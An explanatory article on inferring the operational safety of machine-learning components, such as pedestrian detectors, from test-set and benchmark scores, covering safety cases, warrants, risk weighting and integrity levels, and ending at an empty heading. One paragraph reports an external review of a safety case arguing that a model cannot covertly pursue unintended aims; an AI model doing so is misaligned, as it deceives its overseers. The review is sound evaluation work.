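# Inferring the operational safety of machine-learning components from test-set and benchmark results

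## Test sets, benchmarks and safety cases

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that has been trained on examples instead of programmed with explicit rules. Pedestrian detectors in cars and software that marks possible tumours on scans are both components of this kind. Before releasing one, developers normally test it on labelled examples kept out of training and count its mistakes. The resulting score often becomes the main support for a much larger claim, that the whole system will behave safely in use.

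Machine-learning researchers developed the held-out score mainly to find out which of several models has the lowest error. Safety engineers developed the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A held-out score can serve as evidence in a safety case only if certain premises hold, including that the tests resemble the conditions of use and that there are enough of them. People seldom write these premises down.

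### Training, validation and test data

Most recognition components are built with supervised learning. Developers collect examples and give each a label stating the right answer, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. A neural network computes its output from the image using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters step by step to reduce the loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that even zero loss does not guarantee a correct answer on the next image from the street.

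Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. The model learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between candidate models, such as a neural network and a decision tree, the example in Runestone Academy's *The Data Split*. They keep the test set, also known as held-out data, out of both steps and use it for the final estimate of how often the chosen model errs. Sebastian Raschka's tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simple two-way split, in which developers randomly assign about two thirds of the data to training and one third to testing. They use the test set only once, since repeated use biases the estimate.

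In his last step, the developer may retrain the model on all the data, including the test set, after obtaining the estimate. This is statistically reasonable, because more examples of the same kind should not make the model worse, but it would startle a safety engineer because nobody has tested the model that ships.

### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

A hypothetical pedestrian detector is tested on 20,000 encounters with a pedestrian and 80,000 stretches of empty road. It misses the pedestrian in 20 of the encounters and reports a pedestrian on 400 of the empty stretches. Its miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it fails to report, is 20 out of 20,000, or 0.1%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of empty stretches on which it reports a pedestrian, is 400 out of 80,000, or 0.5%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 99,580 out of 100,000, or 99.58%.

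Accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. A detector that never reported anybody would still score 80% on this test set, with a miss rate of 100%. The other two measures have to be interpreted together. Most detectors compute a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a very low miss rate means little without the rate of unnecessary braking.

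### What the test error estimates

Why should 20,000 past encounters tell anyone about future ones? The standard answer treats the test as a sampling problem, much like an opinion poll. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities. The first is the error that the developer observes on the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

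Here $f$ is the trained model, $n$ is the number of test cases, $x_i$ is the input of the $i$-th case, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the scoring rule. For a miss rate, the test cases are encounters with a pedestrian, and $\ell$ equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. In the example, $\hat{R}(f)$ is 20/20,000, or 0.001.

The second quantity is the one that matters, the expected error on new cases:

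$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the input and right answer of a case that chance will pick from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. If the test cases come from the same distribution, and the developer settled on the model without using them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}(f)\big] = R(f).$$

Each term in the sum has expected value $R(f)$, so their mean does too. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many hypothetical test sets. A single test set can still make $f$ look better than it is.

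The sampling condition is usually called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Identical distribution makes the estimate right on average, and independence between the test cases makes it precise. Twenty thousand copies of one randomly chosen encounter would give an unbiased but almost worthless estimate, because they contain no more information than a single encounter. For independent cases and a bounded scoring rule, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, derives an error margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

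The test data are also independent of the model, and the error on the training data is not a suitable estimate of the true error because it lacks this independence. Training fits the model to every training example, so each term in the training average depends on the whole data set, and the law of large numbers no longer applies to the sum. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the training error usually understates the true error, sometimes by a wide margin.

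Freiesleben and Zezulka describe these conditions, together with a large enough sample, as sufficient but not strictly necessary. For instance, some dependence between model and test data is tolerable, though it may widen the error margin considerably. Strictly, the i.i.d. assumption concerns only the test cases and the distribution they share. It is a separate empirical claim that the component will meet the same distribution on the road, and this claim is easy to overlook because the formulas use the same letters, $X$ and $Y$, for both. If it holds, the invented detector should produce about 1,000 misses a year in a fleet with one million pedestrian encounters a year.

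### How held-out scores became the standard

The practice of testing on shared data began with handwriting recognition. In the late 1950s, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs collected 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers and stored them on punch cards to test other researchers' recognition methods on the same data. One method, by Woody Bledsoe and a colleague named Browning, had reached 78.4% accuracy on its inventors' own characters, but Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, report that its accuracy was 19.6% on the Bell Labs set. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data. The method still got about 60% of the characters wrong, and Bledsoe suggested that the data set was too small.

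The practice became widespread because of research funding. By the 1980s many American funding agencies distrusted artificial intelligence, which had delivered far less than promised. Starting in 1986, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, won back support with an approach later called the Common Task Framework, which combined a precisely defined task, shared data, and scoring by a neutral body, the national standards institute NIST. One participant recalled that researchers who at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

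A benchmark consists of a prediction task, a data set with a fixed split into training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Another is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998. It was built from data in which the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split them again. This made the two parts alike, which helps in comparing methods fairly, but it also removed the one respect in which the original test had resembled deployment, where the writers may well differ from those who supplied the training data.

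Benchmarks are good for comparing models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt reviews evidence that the ranking of image models stays much the same from one data set to another, while their accuracies do not carry over even between similar sets. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a safety argument depends on the accuracy itself.

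### Hazard, risk and the conditions of use

Safety engineering starts with what could go wrong. The National Academies, adapting an international standard, define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian it has not detected. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting, so safety is a matter of degree and partly of social judgement. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but the safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks acceptable safety requires more. His slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) compare the industry's definition to calling food non-toxic, when food should also be edible.

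In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) works through the method for a self-driving lorry on freeways. Engineers first define the lorry's operating conditions and break them down into scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in from the left. The possible hazards include a front, rear or side collision and leaving the road, and the harms range up to death. In his example, the tolerable rate is one death in 100 million hours. The engineers work backwards from that figure to a minimum following distance, and then to requirements on braking, steering and perception. They consider how accurate the learned component must be only after setting these requirements.

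A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it to include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features (quoted in Claytex's *Understanding Operational Design Domain to create Informed Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*). A simple example is "freeways, in daytime, in good weather". Actual conditions may differ from the intended ones, so HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that engineers also describe a "target operating domain", the conditions the vehicle will really face in service.

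An operational profile adds the probability that each kind of input occurs in actual use, such as the proportion of pedestrians who are children or of encounters that take place at dusk. Two towns within the same operational design domain can have quite different profiles, for example if one has a school on every route. In the formulas above, $R(f)$ describes operation only if the average is taken over the distribution given by this profile. A list of permitted conditions cannot supply that distribution because it contains no probabilities.

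### Claim, evidence and warrant

Safety engineers present the results of this work in a safety case. BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, ties a safety case to "a specific application in a specific operating environment", so one written for one city does not automatically cover another. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring its performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

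At its smallest, a safety argument fits into three boxes. For the invented detector they might read:

- Claim: on this city's streets, by day and in dry weather, the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the shuttle bus to be acceptably safe.
- Evidence: on 20,000 held-out encounters it missed 20.
- Warrant: the held-out encounters occur in the same proportions as encounters on these streets, the model had no access to them during training, and the rest of the bus can cope with one miss in a thousand.

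The warrant is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. Writers often leave it out, and readers charitably fill it in. Once it is written out, readers can check each part and possibly refute it. The last part fails if, for example, the operator's target is at most one miss in ten million. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the same structure from the theory of psychological testing, where a score justifies an inference only together with stated assumptions, and researchers must narrow the inference if the evidence for those assumptions is weak.

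### Where the two fields differ

The National Academies committee concluded that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact. An error rate of 5% on ImageNet counts as excellent, while critical subsystems in safety engineering may have to fail less than once in a billion. The committee considers this gap in error rates essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

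A deeper difference is in how components are specified. In conventional engineering, testers check each component against a written description of what it must do. The National Academies observe that the training examples are the specification for a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete. The intended environment likewise tends to be whatever the data happen to contain. Dietterich adds that developers often use data collected for other purposes, which may not cover the operational domain well. If the component operates mostly in a region that the data cover poorly, its error there can be arbitrarily large, and the statistical guarantees do not apply.

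Nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car, and mathematical proofs about network behaviour do not yet scale to large networks. Verification therefore still has to rely on testing, as the committee accepts. Under its proposal, engineers still use held-out data, but a separate verification team collects the test cases and engineers measure the error rate within each scenario.

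## The argument from a test score to safe operation, premise by premise

An operator plans to install the pedestrian detector from the earlier example on a fleet of shuttle buses. The fleet will encounter pedestrians a million times a year, and the operator will tolerate at most one miss in ten million encounters, or about one in ten years. The developer concludes from the test result that the detector is safe to deploy. That conclusion needs at least six premises besides the test result.

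Evidence: the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of 20,000 held-out encounters.

1. The score measures what causes harm. Otherwise a missed pedestrian at the back of the pavement counts as much as one stepping off the kerb, and the score can improve without preventing a single collision.
2. There are enough tests for the claimed rate. Even a perfect result on 20,000 encounters could not establish a rate of one miss in ten million, because a detector a hundred times worse than that would probably get a perfect result too.
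3. The tests represent the conditions of use. If they do not, 99.9% is an average over some other mix of streets and people, and the figure for this city could be better or worse.
4. The tests cover rare dangerous cases. If no test includes a child running out from behind a parked van, the score is the same whether the detector would find all such children or none.
5. Conditions stay stable. A new camera, or a sudden fashion for electric scooters, can make last year's score a poor guide to this year's misses.
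6. The test data are independent of training and model selection. If the detector has already had the test images in training, or the developer picked it because it did well on them, the true miss rate is probably above 0.1%.

Conclusion: the detector is safe to deploy.

Even if all six premises hold for the measured rate of 0.1%, they establish only that the fleet will miss about 1,000 pedestrians a year in ways that matter for safety. The acceptable rate depends on the operator's target, and here the measured rate is 10,000 times too high. The conclusion could still hold if the target applies to the bus as a whole, but then the radar, the brakes and the rest of the bus would have to compensate for 9,999 of every 10,000 misses.

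### A missing warrant

The score is still relevant evidence. If the detector had found only 90% of the pedestrians, the operator would have good reason to keep the buses in the depot. But the developer has left out the warrant and drawn a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows.

Safety engineers have names for mistakes of this sort. In the mid-2000s Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined two safety cases for European airspace and one for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland, and found faulty reasoning in all three. They started from three textbook classes of fallacy: irrelevant premises, inherently faulty inferences, and too little evidence. One of the airspace cases had many irrelevant premises. For example, it defended the design of a training programme for flight crews with four premises, three of which stated only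 that someone had specified parts of the programme. The waste-store case described its treatment of uncertainty as conservative but gave no evidence for this, which the reviewers classed as omission of key evidence.

The argument from a test score is of the same kind as the waste store argument. Greenwell and colleagues' final list also includes two narrower faults, an insufficient sample and an unrepresentative one, which correspond to the premises about the number of tests and the conditions of use. Applying such labels takes considerable judgement. In one airspace safety case, the two reviewers found 29 fallacies between them but agreed on only four, partly because one of them stopped marking an inference that kept recurring.

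*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the weaknesses of safety arguments into seven broad categories. One covers logical fallacies, with the same three classes, and another covers unsound evidence. The paper's examples of unsound evidence concern the wind limits of a small drone. The training data may lack the wind patterns around tall buildings, the wind in the area may change over time, the metric may not account for the ageing of the airframe, or the tests may have left out turbulence. A developer can answer objections like these with more evidence or a narrower claim.

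### What the score is for

How much the omission matters depends on how the developer uses the score. If the score is the whole argument for safety, the conclusion is unsupported unless every premise holds and the measured rate is tolerable.

The safety argument may instead rest on both the score and other safeguards, such as a radar, a low speed limit and an attendant on board. Such an argument can still hold despite some error in the score, provided that the other safeguards work when the detector fails. This additional premise may be false, because low sun, for example, can dazzle the camera and the attendant at the same time.

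The most modest use of a test score is to support a narrower claim, for instance that the detector misses about one pedestrian in a thousand on encounters like those in the test set. This requires little more than correct labels, a fair number of independent tests, and data not used in training or selection. The claim is often sound, but it isn't yet about safety, and a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a safety claim.

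### Critics of evaluation practice

Machine-learning researchers have themselves criticised the inference from test scores to behaviour in use. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a held-out score guarantees nothing about behaviour in deployment, and that 99% accuracy can hide severe failures in the remaining 1%. They also recall that testing was not always purely statistical. In the 1980s, evaluators of language software proposed supplementing random samples with sets of sentences that expressed one meaning in different words. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say the later reliance on held-out data was arguably a side effect of the success of statistical methods in the 1990s.

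A year later, for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, of which 195 evaluated a model. In 175 of these, the researchers used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and they reported error bars in only 26. These practices are understandable in research, where the purpose is usually to compare learning methods, but they cause problems when application developers adopt them.

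Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that together make accuracy look like fitness for use:

- only consequences matter;
- inputs and correct answers capture everything relevant about the setting;
- the inputs can be ignored once the outputs are known;
- benefits and harms reduce to a single number;
- all errors are equally bad;
- the test data give a good estimate of accuracy in use.

Five of the six premises concern whether the score measures what causes harm. This emphasis is useful because discussions of test data tend to focus on the sample.

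Practitioners know the problem well. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes conversations in which a product manager complains that a system does not work in the application, and the engineer can only repeat that it did well on the test set. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 283 reported failures of deployed systems from 2012 to 2021 and objects that scholars and policymakers too often assume such products work at all. The collection includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it cannot show how common failure is. Some of the cases also do not involve a misread test score, because the system attempted a task that no model could perform or the vendor overstated what the product could do.

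### Burton's causal model

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) tries to make the warrant explicit by tracing a failure back to its origin. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves an insufficiency in the model. A particular input exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. If nothing later in the system compensates, the system acts unsafely. On the buses, the cause might be too few training images with umbrellas, which leaves a detector that depends too much on visible heads. When someone under an umbrella steps into the road, the detector misses them, and if the radar check also fails, the bus does not brake.

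Burton expresses the safety requirement as a condition on probabilities. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

Here $i$ is an input and $P(i)$ is its probability in operation. $A(i)$ is true if the input satisfies the stated assumptions about the environment, and $G(i)$ is true if the system responds as it should. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability of a proper response, which would be 0.9999999 for the operator's target.

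Nobody can calculate the left-hand side for a city street, because nobody knows $P(i)$ completely. Developers therefore substitute the share of test inputs that the system handled properly, which amounts to treating every tested input as equally probable. Burton calls the step from such measurements to the real condition a "leap of faith" and wants to make it as small as possible. Four categories of evidence contribute:

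- The measured failure rate of the system, which is where the 99.9% belongs.
- Studies of the model's insufficiencies, such as whether its misses are scattered or come in long runs, and how it copes with small changes to the image.
- Measures during operation, such as comparing the camera's output with radar. Engineers judge these by the proportion of dangerous errors they catch.
- Measures during design, such as balancing the training data or restricting the conditions in which the system may operate.

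Burton argues that no category of evidence would normally be enough by itself, and engineers repeat the cycle until the combined argument is convincing. The model is mainly useful for showing where a test score fits and what other evidence is needed. It does not show how much each kind of evidence strengthens the argument. Burton also sets aside whether the assumptions $A$ are valid and remain so during operation, so the premise that conditions stay stable needs a separate defence.

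### The case for relying on test scores

A defender of test scores can accept most of these criticisms and still ask what should replace the scores. Engineers have no complete specification of a pedestrian to check the detector against. Burton concludes that assuring the safety of learned components will require statistical arguments about remaining failure rates, and such arguments have to start from measurements. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that tests on data from the training distribution would give good guarantees if developers could establish the distribution in use. On this view, engineers still have to establish the missing premises, and once they do, the score can be substantial evidence of safe operation.

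*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) illustrates some of this work with an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A hazard assessment rates the loss of this warning as minor, because the pilots are also looking out for the signs, and allows it a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Further analysis assigns missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight, or 2 in 10,000 per sign, since there are two signs per flight on average. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. From the limit per sign and this confirmation rule, engineers can work out how often the neural network may miss the sign in a single image.

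If errors on the 12 images were independent and six detections were enough, even a network that missed the sign in 12% of images would meet the limit. A mediocre score can therefore support a safety claim if someone has derived how the score relates to safe operation. Without that derivation, even a score of 99.9% may be useless. However, the errors are probably not independent, because successive images of one sign are much alike and glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. The safety objective is also mild because a pilot is watching. An operator without that backup would need a far stricter objective.

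Some evidence from medicine also suggests that any testing is better than none. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Recalled devices averaged about two recalls each if their makers had validated them, whether on existing data or in a prospective trial, and 3.4 if they had no reported validation. Because these averages include only devices with at least one recall, they cannot show whether testing on existing data prevents recalls as well as a trial does.

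Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar raw difference among 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Devices whose public documents did not state whether they had one had an adjusted risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) included 1, which means no difference.

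The defence is good when someone has checked the premises behind the score. Anyone who makes it accepts that the score does not establish those premises, and that the developer has to establish them some other way.

### Recent safety arguments

Developers still often fail to supply them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) studied the public documents for the same 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study, and about half of these did not state its design. Fewer than a third gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether the test patients resembled those in a given hospital. The regulator may have seen more than it published, but the usual route to clearance requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market,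 as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains.

Written safety cases have the same weakness. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and cite evaluation results without stated quality criteria as an example of a recurring weakness. AI Lab Watch says in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers of the most advanced models usually publish test results without explaining why those results indicate safety.

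The closest examination of a single case is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind had argued, largely from test results, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. They praised it as unusually explicit but found that some of its steps lacked warrants. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on the test tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

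The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research, which could reasonably leave more gaps. Even so, their two verdicts concern the same test results, and those results supported the claim about the test tasks better than the claim about actual use.

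## Accuracy and risk

A miss rate shows how often a detector fails, but safety depends on how much harm the failures cause. A short formula connects the two. Engineers divide everything the component may meet in use into cases, such as an adult on the pavement 40 metres ahead or a child at the kerb 10 metres ahead. The risk per encounter is then

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i p_i \, e_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that an encounter belongs to case $i$, $e_i$ is the probability that the component makes an error in that case, and $s_i$ is the severity, meaning the average harm from such an error. The average includes errors that hurt nobody, which are the majority. If one miss in a hundred leads to a serious injury, the severity is 0.01 serious injuries per miss.

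If all errors have the same severity $s$, it can be moved outside the sum:

$$\text{Risk} = s\sum_i p_i \, e_i = s \times \text{error rate}$$

The more accurate of two models is also the safer one if all errors are equally severe, because accuracy is one minus the error rate. When some errors are more severe than others, the more accurate model can be the more dangerous one.

Safety engineers already rank hazards by likelihood and severity. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, states that rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to tackle first. The car industry standard ISO 26262 grades each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the accident). Machine-learning data sets rarely contain such information. The National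 Academies would like public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose 400 of the 20,000 encounters in the running example involve a child at the kerb, and the other 19,600 involve adults on the pavement, well away from the bus. Detector A misses 20 adults and no children, while detector B misses 20 children (5% of them) and no adults. Both have a miss rate of 0.1%, and either would miss about 1,000 people a year across the fleet.

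Nearly all the adults stay on the pavement, so perhaps one miss in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. For the children it might be one in 100. At these invented rates, detector A's misses would cause one serious injury a century and detector B's would cause ten a year.

A detector's recall is the share of real objects it finds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Common objects also dominate overall recall. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) describes a benchmark for devices that warn visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in its test set, and a model could have high overall recall while missing every fire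 hydrant.

False alarms have severities too. A false alarm on a warning device only makes it vibrate unnecessarily, but needless emergency braking on a bus can throw a standing passenger to the floor, so a bus operator cannot set the severity of false alarms to zero.

Language models now do very well on tests of medical knowledge, but their advice can still put patients at risk of severe harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions by how much wrongly taking or omitting each one would harm the patient. The share of cases in which a model's advice could have led to severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

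### Frames and encounters

The unit used to count errors can matter even more than how severe they are. Detectors usually process video one image, or frame, at a time, and researchers often report errors per frame, but pedestrians are hurt in encounters that last many frames.

Consider a detector that misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames, with ten frames to an encounter. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing all ten is

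$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in ten trillion. If the errors are fully dependent, so that the detector misses a given pedestrian in every frame or in none, the chance is 5%. For a fleet with a million encounters a year, this is the difference between one complete miss in ten million years and 50,000 a year.

Real errors normally lie somewhere between these extremes, as with the glare on the No Entry signs in Pai's aircraft example. If an umbrella hides the pedestrian throughout one encounter in a thousand, and the detector misses 4.9% of frames at random in all the others, the miss rate is 5% per frame and 0.1% per encounter, as in the running example. The per-encounter rate cannot be worked out from the per-frame rate alone.

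Long runs of misses occur. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that failed to find a car ahead in its own lane for 38 frames in a row, at two frames a second. The detector missed about 40% of cars overall, so if its errors were independent, the probability of such a run would be less than one in a quadrillion.

Measuring errors per encounter can still be too coarse, because the detector may find the pedestrian too late. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a set of simulated road-crossing tests, counts a collision as avoided only if the system perceives the pedestrian in at least three consecutive frames, early enough for emergency braking. Suppose the bus can stop only if the detector finds the pedestrian in three consecutive frames within the first five. With a 5% miss rate per frame and independent errors, the bus fails to stop in 5.7% of encounters, slightly more than the 5% with fully dependent errors.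 Independent errors therefore hardly help when the bus needs several detections quickly, although they greatly reduce failures when one detection is enough.

### Safety targets

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, defines four safety integrity levels, each a band of permitted rates of dangerous failure. Level 4 is the strictest. The table follows Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*, and its upper limits match those that Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, take from the standard.

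| Integrity level | Failures per demand (low demand) | Failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A pedestrian detector on a bus has to work all day, so the hourly column applies to it. The low-demand column, where one miss in a thousand falls on the border between levels 2 and 3, is for functions such as an emergency shutdown, which have to act no more than once a year, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

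If the fleet runs for 200,000 hours a year, 1,000 misses come to 0.005 an hour. If all of them were dangerous, that would be 500 times the upper limit for level 1, the most lenient. The operator's target of one miss in ten million encounters comes to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour, which falls within level 2 and is demanding but not extreme.

Some industries set stricter limits. Goldman and Tsotsos cite $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. Comparing an error rate per image with these limits requires converting it to an hourly rate. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. A classifier with a 1% error rate, which they give for the best ImageNet classifiers when allowed five guesses, would misclassify about 1,080 of them. How many of these errors are dangerous depends on how they cluster into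 encounters and how the vehicle responds.

The standard also prescribes development techniques for each integrity level. SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* objects that some people treat the use of these techniques as proof that a system achieves the level's failure rate. In its view, any link between the techniques and the failure rate holds at best on average.

### Measures that take account of harm

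Researchers have developed measures that come closer to risk than accuracy does. The simplest is a severity-weighted miss rate,

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i \, m_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $i$ now runs over the test cases, and $m_i$ is 1 if the detector missed the person in case $i$ and 0 if it did not. With the invented severities above, detector A scores about 0.005% and detector B about 4.8%. Developers can also build such weights into the loss function, so that training puts more effort into avoiding the worst errors.

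The weights have to come from somewhere, and physics supplies some of them. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) weights each frame of missed danger by the cyclist's kinetic energy, so a cyclist at twice the speed counts four times as much. Kaul and colleagues use the braking that a missed object would have required. For a stationary object at distance $d$, a vehicle with speed $v$ and reaction time $t$ must brake at

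$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}.$$

A bus travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can brake gently, at 0.7 m/s², to stop for someone 50 metres away. At 10 metres it must brake at 4.6 m/s², which the researchers class as critical. They applied required deceleration and two related measures to three detectors, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their danger thresholds.

Another approach is to calculate recall only for the objects that matter, such as those in the vehicle's path or within its braking distance. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025, work dating from 2022) puts the braking distance at 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h. The researchers trained 44 pedestrian detectors of four designs. On the usual benchmark measure, which distant pedestrians dominate, one design came second and another last.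 The two changed places when the researchers counted only clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance and treated detections as false alarms only if they were unrelated to any real pedestrian. The best design was the same on both measures.

Deciding which objects are in a vehicle's path is difficult. Kaul and colleagues filtered out objects that the vehicle could not reach, but their filter had no information about lanes. On one data set, about 90% of the missed cars that the filter rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend using their measures to find errors worth a closer look and advise against using them to certify safety.

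*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent reversal. Its score, EC-IoU, measures how well the predicted outline of an object overlaps the real one, with extra weight on the side nearest the vehicle. An outline that is too far away is dangerous because the vehicle may plan for more room than it has. The researchers trained versions of SparseDrive, a model that turns sensor data into a planned path, with this weighting in the loss function. They compared these versions with the original by NDS, a standard score for detection quality, and by how often the planned path led to a collision.

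| Version of SparseDrive | Ordinary score (NDS) | Safety-aware score (EC-IoU) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| Moderate weighting | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| Strong weighting | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

A developer who chose by NDS, the ordinary accuracy score, would have picked the version with the most collisions. The two new versions were trained on the safety-aware score, so their better results on it were expected. Their lower collision rates, based on ten training runs per version, are more informative. NDS still had some value. An older model, UniAD, had a lower NDS than all three versions (49.80%) and a far higher collision rate (0.610%). In the team's earlier simulations, the correlation with collision rates was 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for a safety-aware variant of it.

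Even a safety measure needs checking against performance on the road, or at least in a simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on recorded driving data with performance in simulation, where the vehicle's own actions affect what happens next. Across eight driving methods, a combined safety-aware score had a correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving quality, though it ranked some methods in the wrong order. The score's collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum on it.

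### When other parts of the system catch the errors

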